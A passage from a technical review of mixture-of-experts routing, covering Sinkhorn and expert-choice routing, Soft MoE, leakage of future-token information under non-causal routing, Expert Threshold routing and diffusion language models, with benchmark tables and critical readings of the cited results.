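| Selective Sinkhorn with noise | 34.37 | 0.6% |

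On enwik8, a byte-prediction benchmark, the best selective version scored 1.128 bits per character, compared with 1.136 for the penalty and 1.138 without balancing (lower is better). On ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, selective Sinkhorn reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 75.1% without balancing and 75.3% for an existing vision model with experts. Adding noise raised its accuracy to 77.4%, so most of the gain on ImageNet came from the noise.

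The perplexity differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the probability of a Sinkhorn step, test perplexity was 34.52 at 10%, 35.19 at 3%, 34.56 at 1% and 34.37 at 0.1%. It's hard to see why 3% would be so much worse than both 10% and 1%, and the difference of more than 0.6 is as large as the gap between the penalty and no balancing. The selective versions did better in most of the comparisons, which is some evidence for them, but I would not conclude much about which variant is best.

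The speed advantage also depends on the baseline. Clark and colleagues had measured an overhead of 1% to 3% for a Sinkhorn router in regular use, compared with 72.5% in the table. The gap probably comes from differences in implementation, hardware and model size. In a small model the experts take little time, so the rescaling makes up more of the total. If a good implementation adds only a few percent, running it rarely saves much less time.

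The experiments also show why the temperature can't simply be lowered to zero. With raw scores, training failed at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 because numbers in the table became too large to store. In the toy case, t1's entry for A at 0.05 would be $e^{100}$, about $10^{43}$, which is too large for a standard 32-bit number. Passing the scores through a softmax first, which keeps them between 0 and 1, avoided the failure. The usual remedy is to work with logarithms, as in the version of the algorithm that Clark and colleagues give.

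Selective Sinkhorn doesn't constrain the load in most training steps. With a 0.1% probability of applying Sinkhorn, a layer routes by plain token choice in about 999 of every 1,000 steps, and a busy expert can overload its device in any of them. The occasional Sinkhorn step can give neglected experts some tokens to learn from, which may be enough to stop the feedback loop behind routing collapse.

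## Experts choose their tokens (2022–2023)

The balanced assignment is hard to compute because it fixes both the number of experts per token and the load of each expert, so making room for one token usually displaces another. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, kept the equal loads but let the number of experts per token vary. Each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the batch, so a token may get several experts, one or none.

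Zhou and colleagues called the method expert choice. Shazeer and colleagues had used almost the same rule for some translation models in 2017, but Zhou and colleagues built their whole design around it and argued that giving tokens unequal amounts of computation was a benefit in itself.

### From matching to sorting

The router scores every token against every expert as usual, which gives a table with one row per token and one column per expert. Token choice picks the highest values in each row. Expert choice picks the highest values in each column, and the number of tokens m that each expert takes is

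$$m=\frac{T\times c}{E}$$

where c is the average number of experts per token. Zhou and colleagues call c the capacity factor, but it isn't slack as it was in the Switch Transformer. Every expert fills all m of its places, and doubling c doubles the computation.

In the toy case with c = 1, each expert takes two tokens. A's scores are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so it takes t1 and t2. B's are 4, 1, 2.5 and 0, so it takes t1 and t3. Both loads are 2 and MaxVio is zero, but both experts process t1 and neither processes t4. The chosen scores add up to 5 + 4 + 4 + 2.5 = 15.5. This is more than the 12.5 of the balanced assignment and the 14 of plain token choice, because t1 can now count twice.

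Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, set out why this is so much easier than matching. Without the condition on tokens, the problem is

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{i=1}^{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{ti}\,h_i(x_t)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t}z_{ti}=m\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad z_{ti}\in\{0,1\}$$

Each constraint now involves a single expert, so the layer can solve each column separately. Sorting each column gives the best solution for the whole table. The layer can run all E sorts in parallel, whereas the number of steps in the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the batch size.

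Prices are also simpler under expert choice. An expert's price is a cut-off between the lowest score it accepts and the highest it rejects, so any price from 3 to 4 works for A and any from 1 to 2.5 works for B. A token goes to every expert whose cut-off it clears, regardless of its scores elsewhere, whereas in a balanced assignment it goes wherever its price-adjusted score is highest.

After the experts have run, the layer returns their outputs to the tokens' original positions and adds them up, weighted by the softmax values from the router:

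$$y(x_t)=\sum_{i\,:\,z_{ti}=1}p_i(x_t)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x_t)$$

The result for t1 is 0.73 times A's output plus 0.27 times B's. The sum for t4 is empty, so t4's vector passes through unchanged, as a dropped token's does.

Zhou and colleagues' method differs from this worked example only in applying the softmax along each row before the experts choose, so each expert ranks tokens by how high its score is relative to the other experts' scores for the same token. In the toy case, A's column becomes 0.73, 0.95, 0.62 and 0.88, so A takes t2 and t4, while B takes t1 and t3. This is the balanced assignment, and every token has an expert, but only because there are two experts. Each token's two softmax values add up to one, so B's ranking is the reverse of A's, and they can't overlap if each takes half the tokens.

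With three experts, some tokens can again be left without an expert. Suppose three tokens have shares of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), and each expert takes the token with the highest share for it. The first token gets two experts, the third gets one, and the second gets none because its shares are nearly even and never the highest for any expert. So with the softmax, the tokens at risk of being left out are those with nearly even shares, whereas with raw scores they are those that score low with every expert.

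### The 2022 pretraining experiments

Zhou and colleagues trained a series of small models with 16 to 128 experts per layer. These models had between 548 million and 3.7 billion parameters and used about 145 million for each token. They also trained a large model with 64 experts and 143 billion parameters, which used 9.8 billion for each token. Expert layers replaced the feed-forward network in every other transformer layer. The training text came from a 1.6-trillion-token collection of web pages, books, conversations and news that Google had assembled for its earlier model GLaM. None of the expert-choice models had a balancing penalty.

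The main baselines were the paper's own versions of Switch, with one expert per token, and GShard, with two. With c = 2, expert choice does as much expert computation as GShard. It reached the same perplexity in less than half as many steps, and each GShard step took 20% longer, so it needed at most about 42% of GShard's training time. It also had better perplexity than GShard at every number of experts from 16 to 128. Expert choice outperformed Switch with c = 1 and even with c = 0.5, which halves the expert computation.

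The paper attributes GShard's slower steps to waiting for the busiest expert. In a blog post with the same title, Zhou (2022) instead explains that token-choice models had to reserve two to eight times the calculated capacity to avoid dropping tokens, while expert choice can use buffers of exactly the right size. On hardware with fixed buffers, processing time depends on the buffer's length, not on how many tokens it holds, so the oversized buffers are probably the better explanation.

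Zhou and colleagues also reported that overflow at some experts in token-choice models reached 20% to 40%, and they considered the problem especially serious early in training. Fedus and colleagues had found that their models typically dropped less than 1% of tokens. The higher figure is for the worst experts, not for a whole layer, but it still suggests that the baselines could have been better balanced, which would have made expert choice look better by comparison. Expert choice would also have looked better because an expert's choice among the tokens depends on later words in the text, which aren't available when a model is generating text. These results made expert choice a serious competitor in 2022, but the factor of two applies only to baselines from 2020 and 2021.

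### Is variable computation useful?

Token choice gives a comma as many experts as a difficult word. Zhou and colleagues thought this was unnecessary and undesirable, and expected a model to do better if it could use more computation on the tokens that need it. They counted the experts assigned to each token in a small model with 64 experts and c = 2. Most tokens had one or two experts, 23% had three or four, and about 3% had more than four. They took this as confirmation that the method learns to vary the computation per token.

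The counts alone don't show that. If each of the 64 experts had picked its tokens at random, about 55% of tokens would have had one or two experts, 27% three or four, and 5% more than four. The measured distribution is slightly narrower. The method produces about this much variation even with random picks, so what matters is whether the extra experts go to the right tokens.

Zhou and colleagues' capped variant is a better test. It limits each token to at most b experts:

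$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{t,i}z_{ti}\,p_i(x_t)+\lambda H(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t z_{ti}=m,\qquad\sum_i z_{ti}\le b,\qquad 0\le z_{ti}\le 1$$

The cap links the columns again, so sorting each column separately no longer solves the problem. As in Sinkhorn routing, the z values can be fractions, and an entropy term H(z) makes the problem easier to solve. Its weight here is very small, λ = 0.001. Dykstra's algorithm solves the problem by adjusting the table to satisfy one set of constraints at a time, cycling through the sets for up to 100 rounds. Each expert then takes the m tokens with the largest values in its column, which keeps the loads equal.

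A cap of 2 has a consequence that the paper doesn't mention. With c = 2, its usual setting, the experts have 2T places between them. If no token can take more than two places, then every token must take exactly two. So this version is the balanced assignment with k = 2, apart from the smoothing and rounding, and it lets us compare matching directly with expert choice. Zhou and colleagues report average accuracy after fine-tuning on eleven language-understanding tasks:

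| Routing | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At most 2 experts per token | 83.2 ± 0.4 |
| At most 3 experts per token | 84.0 ± 0.4 |
| No limit | 84.0 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed hash table | 81.3 ± 0.1 |

Removing the cap gained 0.8 points, slightly more than the stated uncertainties. Raising the cap from 2 to 3 gained just as much, so the few tokens with more than three experts seem to have added little. The experiment doesn't show what caused the gain. Some tokens may benefit from a third expert, as the argument for variable computation predicts. Or the matching may hurt performance by assigning tokens to experts that gave them low scores, in which case the gain would come from avoiding those pairings.

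The hash table did worst, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that balance alone doesn't produce all the benefits. This seems right, but the hash table maps each token to a single expert, so part of the gap may come from less computation.

Sun and colleagues trained a model with 575 million parameters, in which experts chose from pools of about 2,000 tokens, and measured which tokens got more experts. The average number of experts per token rose steadily with the model's prediction error, as defenders of expert choice would hope. But the first token of a sequence had about ten experts on average, far more than any other, and early tokens are hard to predict because they have little context. Position may therefore explain part of the pattern. With Sun and colleagues' own method, which gives each expert a fixed cut-off, computation varied much less with error, yet the model predicted text better.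 The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result makes it doubtful that the benefit comes from giving more computation to the hardest tokens.

The size of the pool had a clearer effect. When Sun and colleagues let the experts choose from 64,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the training loss fell from 2.874 to 2.836, and a pool of 512,000 brought no further gain. In a small pool, an expert has to take its share from one or two documents, even if few of their tokens are a good match for it. Qiu and colleagues found the same problem when they computed the balancing penalty over micro-batches.

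### Tokens without an expert

Expert choice gives every expert the same load, but it doesn't guarantee that every token gets an expert. Li and colleagues gave this as one reason for using token choice in their own experiments. Some tokens get more computation than others, some get none from the experts, and a rule guaranteeing each token at least one expert would complicate the method.

Expert choice can leave many tokens without an expert. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, measured the share of such tokens in image models, where the tokens are small patches of a picture. With c = 1 and 16 to 32 experts, about 15% of tokens commonly had no expert. With 100 to 1,000 experts, the share rose above 40% or 50% in some layers, because most of the experts picked the same tokens.

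If the experts chose at random with c = 1, about 36% of tokens would have no expert. A figure of 15% means the experts divided the tokens fairly well. At 50%, their choices overlap more than they would by chance, so many experts do similar work even though each has a full load. MaxVio is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

Under expert choice, a token that no expert picks gets no expert computation. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* that "no tokens are dropped", which is true only in the sense that no expert's buffer can overflow.

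Whether missing an expert does much harm is less clear. In the image models, expert choice missed more tokens than token choice did and still performed better. Puigcerver and colleagues explain that when a token-choice layer drops a token, the computation reserved for it may go to waste, whereas under expert choice another token fills the slot. A little slack (c = 1.125) reduced the number of missed tokens, but it improved performance only slightly and made the steps slower.

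Which tokens are dropped seems to matter more than how many. For a token-choice model with 32 experts and k = 1, Puigcerver and colleagues compared the usual rule, which fills the experts' buffers in order of token position, with one that serves the highest-scoring tokens first. The change raised ImageNet accuracy from 64.5% to 68.9% when the model had only ten labelled examples per class. Expert choice gives high-scoring tokens priority by design. When token choice did so too, in models with 128 experts in each of the last four layers, expert choice scored 69.4% and token choice 69.1%. Much of expert choice's advantage on images may therefore come from dropping low-scoring tokens, which token choice can also do.

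*CIPHER-MoE* (2026) reports related evidence from a language model that caps each expert's load. When an expert was full, dropping the rejected assignment worked better than sending the token to another suitable expert with room. The proposed explanation is that redirected tokens interfere with the second expert's specialisation. This result agrees with the failure of Fedus and colleagues' No-Token-Left-Behind, and suggests that a bad pairing can be worse than none. But a rejected token keeps its other experts, and the model's shared experts process every token regardless of the router, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a token has no expert at all.

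### Soft MoE: every expert gets a mixture

Puigcerver and colleagues proposed Soft MoE to avoid missed tokens altogether. Each expert has a fixed number of slots, and the layer fills each slot with a weighted average of all the tokens in the sequence or image, instead of assigning tokens to experts.

Every slot j has its own learned vector, which gives a score $s_{tj}$ for each token t. A softmax down the column turns these scores into dispatch weights, which set how much of each token goes into the slot:

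$$D_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{t'}e^{s_{t'j}}},\qquad \tilde x_j=\sum_t D_{tj}\,x_t$$

The slot's expert processes the mixture $\tilde x_j$ and produces an output $\tilde y_j$. A second softmax, along the row this time, gives the combine weights, which set how much of each slot's output goes back to each token:

$$C_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{j'}e^{s_{tj'}}},\qquad y_t=\sum_j C_{tj}\,\tilde y_j$$

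The layer uses no sorting or cut-off, so a small change in the scores always produces a small change in the output, and ordinary gradient descent can train the whole layer. The amount of computation depends on the number of slots, not the number of experts. With as many slots as tokens, the experts use about as much computation as the feed-forward network they replace.

Load balance is automatic here because each expert processes the same number of slots for every input. MaxVio is always zero, so no balancing penalty is needed. But some experts can still be more useful than others, and some tokens better represented. Suppose A and B have one slot each, with the scores from the toy case. A's slot is then about 64% t1, 24% t2, 9% t3 and 3% t4, and B's is 77% t1, 4% t2, 17% t3 and 1% t4. The layer hasn't dropped t4, but across both slots t4's shares add up to less than 5% of one slot, while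 t1's add up to 142%. The combine weights are the same softmax values as before. They add up to 3.19 for A and 0.81 for B, so A has about four times as much influence on the output, even though both experts do the same amount of work.

Puigcerver and colleagues found the same kind of inequality in a trained image model. Between 15% and 20% of tokens contributed no more than 0.25 of a slot in total, and 2% to 5% contributed more than two slots. The most influential expert had 3 times the weight of the least influential in some layers and 14 times in others. Soft MoE equalizes computing time across experts, but the preferences that produced uneven loads under token choice remain in the weights.

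The method worked very well on images. Puigcerver and colleagues trained more than a hundred models on a private Google collection of over four billion pictures, and Soft MoE was more accurate than dense models, token choice and expert choice at any given training cost. One version with 27 billion parameters took only 2% longer per image than a dense model with 669 million. They also tested how much of the benefit came from learning the mixtures, using a small model with 256 experts:

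| Filling of the slots | Accuracy on the training collection's classes (%) | ImageNet accuracy from ten examples per class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mixtures (Soft MoE) | 54.3 | 74.8 |
| Equal average of all tokens | 51.8 | 70.0 |
| One token each, by position | 51.5 | 69.1 |
| No experts (dense model) | 48.3 | 62.3 |

The version that sends the first token to the first expert, the second to the second, and so on ignores the image's content, just as a hash layer ignores context. It still achieved slightly more than half of the improvement over the dense model. Much of the benefit of many experts came from the extra parameters and a stable, even division of work, and the rest came from learned routing.

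Soft MoE works best with one slot per expert, so it needs many experts and a lot of memory. Language is a harder problem because every slot mixes all the tokens in a text, including later ones. Puigcerver and colleagues left models that generate text from left to right for future work. Three years later, Li still found no demonstration that soft routing runs more efficiently in very large text generators with experts spread over many devices.

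## The conflict with left-to-right generation (2021–2026)

Balanced matching and expert choice also let later tokens affect earlier ones, though less visibly than Soft MoE does. Each expert processes whole tokens, but which tokens it gets depends on all the scores in the batch, including those of tokens later in the text.

The toy case shows this if t1 to t4 are four consecutive tokens and t4 is replaced with a token u that scores 0 with A and 3 with B. The first three tokens keep their scores. Under the balanced assignment, t1 moves from B to A because u takes one of B's two places. Under expert choice with raw scores, B takes t1 and u instead of t1 and t3, which leaves t3 with no expert.

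An ordinary language model must predict each token using only the tokens before it. In training it makes these predictions for every position of a text at once, so a mask in the attention layers blocks each position from using later ones. Feed-forward networks and token-choice routers handle each token separately, so they add no information from later tokens. Token-choice routing is therefore causal, meaning that a token's experts don't depend on later tokens. A balancing penalty leaves it causal because the penalty affects routing only in later batches.

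Routing that isn't causal can leak information during training. The batch already contains the correct next token, so the assignment can carry information about that token back to the position that should be predicting it. The model can then reach a low loss using information it won't have when it generates text. Generation is a separate problem because the model produces one token at a time, so the batch that the rule needs doesn't exist. With 16 experts and c = 1, each expert's fair share of a single token is one-sixteenth of a token. Generation therefore needs a different rule, which the router wasn't trained under. A repair can fix one of these problems without fixing the other. For example, shuffling the batch can remove most of the leakage, but it doesn't supply a batch at generation.

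### How much information can leak

Wang and colleagues calculated how much information an expert-choice assignment could carry. An expert that takes m of T tokens can do so in $\binom{T}{m}$ ways, and E experts choose independently. The base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations is the number of bits needed to say which one occurred. Dividing by T gives the bits per token in one layer:

$$\frac{1}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{m}^{E}\;>\;c\,\log_2\frac{1-R}{R},\qquad R=\frac{c}{E}=\frac{m}{T}$$

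With 16 experts and an average of two per token, R is 1/8 and the right-hand side is 2 × log₂7, or about 5.6 bits. Nine such layers can carry more than 50 bits per token. That is more than enough to identify the next token, since picking one entry from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. The true count is higher, because for a large pool of tokens the left-hand side approaches 8.7 bits per layer, or about 78 bits for all nine.

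This counts the possible assignments, though, and a trained model may use very little of that capacity. An assignment normally depends mostly on the token itself and the text before it, which the model is allowed to use.

Sun and colleagues arrive at a much lower limit. An expert takes every token that clears its cut-off, so later tokens can influence its choices only by changing that number. If the cut-off is stored in 32 bits, at most 32 bits can leak through each expert, however many tokens are in the pool. For the same nine layers of 16 experts, the limit is 4,608 bits in total, which is 9 bits per token in a pool of 512 tokens, about 0.6 in a pool of 8,192, and less than 0.01 in a pool of half a million.

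Reaching the higher limit requires cut-offs of unlimited precision and very contrived scores. Sun and colleagues construct an example in which each token's score falls exactly in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still lie, so each decision reveals one more binary digit of the cut-off. Nothing suggests that a real router does this. But even 9 bits per token would help a lot in predicting the next word, so small pools are a concern under either calculation.

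Wang and colleagues also tested for leakage directly. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and had the experts choose from pools of 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens (a quarter of a training sequence, one sequence and four sequences). With pools of 512, the loss was abnormally low, by about 10%. A smaller pool should, if anything, make the loss worse, because the experts have fewer tokens to choose from. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the tokens before forming the pools, so that a pool no longer held a continuous piece of text.

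This is good evidence that the model was using neighbouring tokens, since the shuffle left the pool size unchanged. Pools of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens showed no comparable drop, consistent with the limit, which shrinks as the pool grows. Wang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, call the leakage fatal for expert choice. Their results support that claim for pools of a few hundred tokens but provide much less evidence about larger ones.

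Balanced matching had shown similar problems two years earlier. Clark and colleagues found that S-BASE's validation loss diverged during training at larger scales unless they shuffled the tokens across devices before matching them. They suspected that the reassignment could subtly leak information from later tokens to earlier ones, and that larger models were better able to exploit this, but said that confirming it needed more work.

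The shuffle that Lewis and colleagues used in BASE to mix subjects must also have prevented most of the leakage. Only 16 of a device's 2,048 tokens went to any one auction, so a token and its successor had less than a 1% chance of ending up in the same one.

### Dropping the constraint at test time

BASE and selective Sinkhorn routing avoid needing a batch at test time by reverting to token choice, but this loses the balance.

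This is equivalent to setting every price to zero. In the toy case, all four tokens go back to A, including t1 and t3, which had trained with B and which A has never learned from. Training should reduce this mismatch over time, because t1's score for B rises if B helps with it, and B may eventually be t1's highest-scoring expert without any price.

Lewis and colleagues measured how much balance remained under token choice by counting the validation tokens that each of the 128 experts received. The load was less even than for Switch or the first-choice experts of their Sparsely Gated MoE, but more even than for that model's second-choice experts. They concluded that a model can learn a reasonably balanced assignment without a penalty. They also argued that uneven loads matter less at test time, because the devices no longer need memory for gradients and optimiser data. An overloaded device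 is therefore less likely to run out of memory, but the other devices still have to wait for it.

So BASE guarantees balance only during training. A less drastic fix would drop the matching but keep the prices. If A's price stays at 1.5, t1 goes to B whatever tokens follow. Wang and colleagues' expert bias is such a stored price. Several fixes for expert choice similarly replace a cut-off computed from the batch with one available in advance.

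### Predicting the selection

*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) used expert choice to skip computation. In each routed block, the only "expert" is the block itself, including both its attention and its feed-forward network. A router scores each token, the block processes the highest-scoring tokens in the sequence, and the rest bypass it through the residual connection. The best version used routing in every other block, and each routed block processed only 256 of the sequence's 2,048 tokens (12.5%). Some of these models matched an ordinary transformer's loss with about half the computation per pass.

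A token is in the top 256 only if few enough later tokens score higher, so the model can't apply the rule while generating. Raposo and colleagues tried two solutions. The first adds a loss term that pushes the router's score above zero for the tokens in the top 256 and below zero for the others. During generation, the cut-off is then fixed at zero, and the block processes any token that scores above it. The added loss term worsened the main language-modelling objective by 0.2% to 0.3%.

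The second repair leaves the router alone and trains a small separate network to predict whether each token will be selected. The predictor receives the same vector as the router, and its errors produce no gradient for the rest of the model, so it does not affect the language-modelling objective.

They report that the prediction was over 97% accurate early in training and soon reached 99%. These figures overstate the predictor's skill, because always answering "not selected" would be right 87.5% of the time. In each routed block, which selects 256 tokens per sequence, 97% accuracy means about 61 wrong decisions per sequence, and 99% means about 20. In a more useful test on 256,000 unseen sequences, or about 500 million tokens, switching from the true top 256 to the predictor made the model only slightly worse.

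The accuracy also limits how much the selection could have leaked about later tokens. If information from the current and earlier tokens predicts a decision correctly 99% of the time, the decision can add at most 0.08 bits about later tokens, or 0.19 bits at 97%. A completely unpredictable one-in-eight selection would carry 0.54 bits. These models apparently made little use of later tokens, although their pool was a single sequence. The result may not hold for a layer with many experts, where prediction errors could add up across experts and send tokens to the wrong network instead of only past a block.

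A predictor also evaluates each token separately, so the number of tokens it selects can vary. The balance, or here the computing budget, holds only to the extent that the predictor reproduces the original selection.

### Larger pools

Choosing from a larger pool reduces the leakage per token and makes the cut-offs steadier. According to Sun and colleagues, the standard deviation of a cut-off across batches is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a pool of $T$ tokens. Increasing the pool from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens should therefore make it about 16 times smaller. In a pool that large, a single token has almost no influence on the cut-off, so the choice for each token is nearly independent of the other tokens.

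But a large pool of tokens during training doesn't provide a pool during generation. A server that handles many users at once could let the experts choose among the tokens being generated for all of them at that moment. This is causal within each text, since none of those tokens comes later in the same text. Sun and colleagues point out that the model's output for one user would depend on what others are asking, which raises privacy and safety concerns. The output would also vary with the number of users. They note that other work makes one routing decision for each segment of text, based on the previous segment.

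### Expert Threshold routing

Sun and colleagues' own repair stores the cut-offs. In each training batch, Expert Threshold routing finds the score that expert choice would have used as expert i's cut-off, which is the m-th highest in that expert's column. Call it $s_i$. Each expert keeps a running average $q_i$ of these values:

$$q_i\leftarrow\beta\,q_i+(1-\beta)\,s_i,\qquad \beta=0.999$$

A token goes to expert i if its score $h_i(x)$ is above $q_i$. The models have 16 routed experts and use an average of one per token, so $q_i$ estimates the score that one sixteenth of all tokens exceed for that expert. With β at 0.999, the moving average used for $q_i$ covers roughly the last 1,000 batches, or about 500 million tokens. The test is the same in training and generation, and it doesn't depend on other tokens in the current text.

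Suppose the stored cut-offs in the toy case are 3.5 for A and 2 for B. With the original four tokens, A takes t1 and t2, and B takes t1 and t3, as under expert choice. The routing is causal, so t3 keeps its place with B if u replaces t4. But B also accepts u, so the load is no longer equal, with three tokens for B and two for A.

Each expert now only has to take one token in 16 on average over the whole training distribution, rather than exactly m tokens from every batch. Sun and colleagues argue that balance on average is enough to prevent routing collapse, but it doesn't stop one device from delaying the others in a particular batch.

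They trained models of two sizes on educational web pages. The smaller has 575 million parameters, uses 195 million of them for each token, and was trained on 10 billion tokens. The larger has 2.4 billion parameters, uses 561 million for each token, and was trained on 11.2 billion tokens. Each expert layer has 16 routed experts and a shared expert that processes every token. The validation losses below for models trained with expert choice were measured using stored cut-offs, so the routing in those evaluations is causal too.

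| Routing | Pool for expert choice | Validation loss, 575 million | Validation loss, 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | | 3.002 | 2.751 |
| Token choice, no balancing | | 2.893 | |
| Token choice, balancing penalty | | 2.892 | 2.687 |
| Token choice, expert bias | | 2.898 | |
| Expert choice | 2,000 | 2.910 | |
| Expert choice | 8,000 | 2.845 | |
| Expert choice | 64,000 | 2.841 | |
| Expert choice | 256,000 | | 2.621 |
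| Expert choice | 512,000 | 2.843 | |
| Expert Threshold | | 2.844 | 2.620 |

In this experiment, expert choice does worse than every version of token choice when the pool is small, and clearly better when it is large. Part of the small pool's problem appears only when the routing rule changes for validation. With a pool of 2,000 tokens, validation loss was 0.036 higher than training loss, while with 8,000 or more the gap was at most 0.005. Sun and colleagues attribute the small pool's gap to noisy cut-offs, which the stored average can't reproduce. Some of the gap could also come from leaked information that was no longer available in validation, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

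Expert Threshold routing matches large-pool expert choice almost exactly at both sizes, so the stored cut-offs work well whether the model uses them during training or only afterwards. The choice between the two methods is therefore mainly practical. Expert choice keeps the loads exactly equal in training, but the devices have to compare scores across a large pool before routing. Expert Threshold routing avoids that comparison, but its loads vary somewhat.

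The advantage over token choice is 0.048 for the smaller model and 0.067 for the larger. Sun and colleagues estimate that the larger token-choice model would need 1.6 times as much text to catch up. The freedom to give tokens different numbers of experts is a more likely cause than better balance. Token choice did just as well with no balancing as with the penalty, so uneven loads weren't hurting its performance in these runs. The token-choice baseline is also fairly limited, because it uses only one routed expert per token, while many recent models use six or more.

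They also report that Expert Threshold routing beat penalised token choice by 2.8 points at the larger model size on CORE, a collection of language tasks. CORE scores are noisy. The smaller token-choice model scored 15.9 with the penalty and 18.0 without it, although the losses differed by only 0.001.

### The warm-up and the load in practice

Early in training, the scores change quickly and the stored cut-offs, which are running averages, lag behind. Most tokens then score below all of the cut-offs, and the experts receive too few tokens to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore use ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, which at half a million tokens per step is about a fifth of the smaller model's training. The routing isn't causal during these steps, but the leakage should be negligible with such a large pool of tokens.

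They call this warm-up crucial, and without it the cut-offs and scores were visibly less stable in the first few thousand steps. A limit on the load kept the experts supplied with tokens during that time, and the smaller model still reached the same final loss of 2.844. Only its CORE score was lower, at 16.9 instead of 19.9, and differences of that size are hard to interpret on this benchmark.

Throughout training, each expert has to process between half and one and a half times its even share of the tokens, and the layer drops any excess. After the warm-up, this limit rarely took effect. The average expert received about 6.5% of the tokens, compared with a target of 6.25%.

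The limits are off when the model is in use, and the cut-offs are averages over the whole training mixture, so loads could be very different on a server that receives mostly one kind of text. Sun and colleagues found that some experts consistently attracted tokens from a code benchmark and others from a mathematics benchmark, which they count as a benefit because it suggests specialisation. The same pattern means that a stream of only code would overload some experts and leave others nearly idle. Expert choice would have split the tokens evenly, but only by sending code to experts that had learned something else.

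A cut-off also doesn't guarantee that every token gets a routed expert, so tokens that get none rely on the shared expert. When they removed the shared expert and let the router assign two experts per token on average instead of one, the loss rose from 2.844 to 2.862 (in runs without the warm-up). They suspect that some tokens got no expert in the early layers.

### Diffusion language models

The conflict goes away if the model doesn't generate from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a sequence made up entirely of mask symbols. At each step, it predicts all the masked positions at once, using context from both sides, and fills in some of them, until the text is complete. Every step processes the full sequence, so the experts have the same kind of batch to choose from in generation as in training. Leakage isn't a problem either, because the tokens the model has to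 predict are masked before the router scores anything.

Zhang and colleagues compared expert choice with several kinds of token choice in such a model. The model had 16 layers, each with 64 routed experts and two shared experts, and only the routing differed between runs. They measured speed in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s) on each GPU, assuming the same theoretical work per step for every method. They also timed how long each run took to reach a training loss of 3.75.

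Only two of the runs have reported step counts. Because each step counts as the same amount of work, the others can be estimated by multiplying speed by time. Scaled from the penalised run without a capacity limit, the estimate for the unbalanced run is 78,900 steps. The measured number was 78,600, so the other estimates should be fairly accurate.

| Routing | TFLOP/s per GPU | Hours to loss 3.75 | Steps to loss 3.75 |
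|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | 52.1 | 10.6 | about 54,000 (estimated) |
| Token choice, no balancing | 44.4 | 18.1 | 78,600 |
| Token choice, penalty, capacity factor 1.0 | 35.4 | about 15 | about 52,000 (estimated) |
| Token choice, penalty, capacity factor 1.25 | 27.0 | about 19 | about 50,000 (estimated) |
| Token choice, penalty, capacity factor 1.5 | 25.9 | about 20 | about 51,000 (estimated) |
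| Token choice, penalty, no capacity limit | 24.9 | 20.7 | 50,600 |

Expert choice reached the target about twice as fast as penalised token choice without a capacity limit. All of that gain came from hardware speed. Expert choice needed slightly more steps, so it learned no more from each token. It reached the target 1.7 times as fast as token choice without balancing, with a factor of about 1.2 from hardware speed and about 1.45 from needing fewer steps. Balance seems to have helped learning by roughly the same amount whether it came from the penalty or from the assignment rule.

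Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed to equal loads. They illustrate this with a different diffusion model, which has 16 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs. Under token choice, one GPU used 70.3 gigabytes of memory and the others used between about 58 and 64. Under expert choice, all eight used the same amount.

Uneven loads can't explain the whole difference, however. The version with a capacity factor of 1.0 ran at only 35.4 TFLOP/s, even though that limit gives the busiest expert no more work than under expert choice. Surprisingly, the unbalanced model was the fastest of the token-choice versions, ahead of one with Wang and colleagues' expert bias at 38.6 TFLOP/s. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the imbalance between devices worse. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in implementation, and a better implementation of token choice might narrow it.

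Expert choice also left some tokens in these models without a routed expert. In a version with an average of eight experts per token, the share of such tokens was 2.7%, averaged over the layers. It was below 1.1% in most middle layers but at least 20% in the first layer. The shared experts still processed these tokens.

Because capacity is a setting under expert choice, Zhang and colleagues could also change it from one step to the next. They tested six schedules that varied the average number of experts per token between 8 and 32, depending on how much of the text was still masked, and compared them with a constant 20 at the same total computation. Only the schedule that increased the number of experts linearly as the text filled in beat the constant setting, with a perplexity of 36.5 compared with 37.1. A schedule that increased the number along a cosine curve scored 37.2, so there is only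 mixed support at this scale for using more experts on nearly complete text. In a model with eight billion parameters, the linear schedule stayed ahead of a constant setting at every checkpoint, both in perplexity and on two question-answering benchmarks.

They describe this control as unavailable to token choice. However, a token-choice model could also vary its total computation by using a different k at each step, but it couldn't set in advance how much of that work each expert would receive.

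## Expert biases as prices: from fixed steps to quantile balancing (2024–2026)

A stored price suits left-to-right generation because it exists before the text begins and no later token can change it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues built a balancing method on such prices. Each expert has an expert bias, a stored number that the layer adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k experts. A bias of −1.5 is the same as a price of 1.5. Most later methods keep this design and change only the rule for updating the bias between batches.

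### The fixed-step rule

Wang and colleagues first pass each score through a function that puts it between 0 and 1, in their main experiments a sigmoid. Call the result $s_i(x)$. The layer picks the k experts with the highest $s_i(x)+b_i$, where $b_i$ is the expert's bias, but it weights their outputs by $s_i(x)$ alone:

$$y=x+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k\text{ of }s+b}s_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

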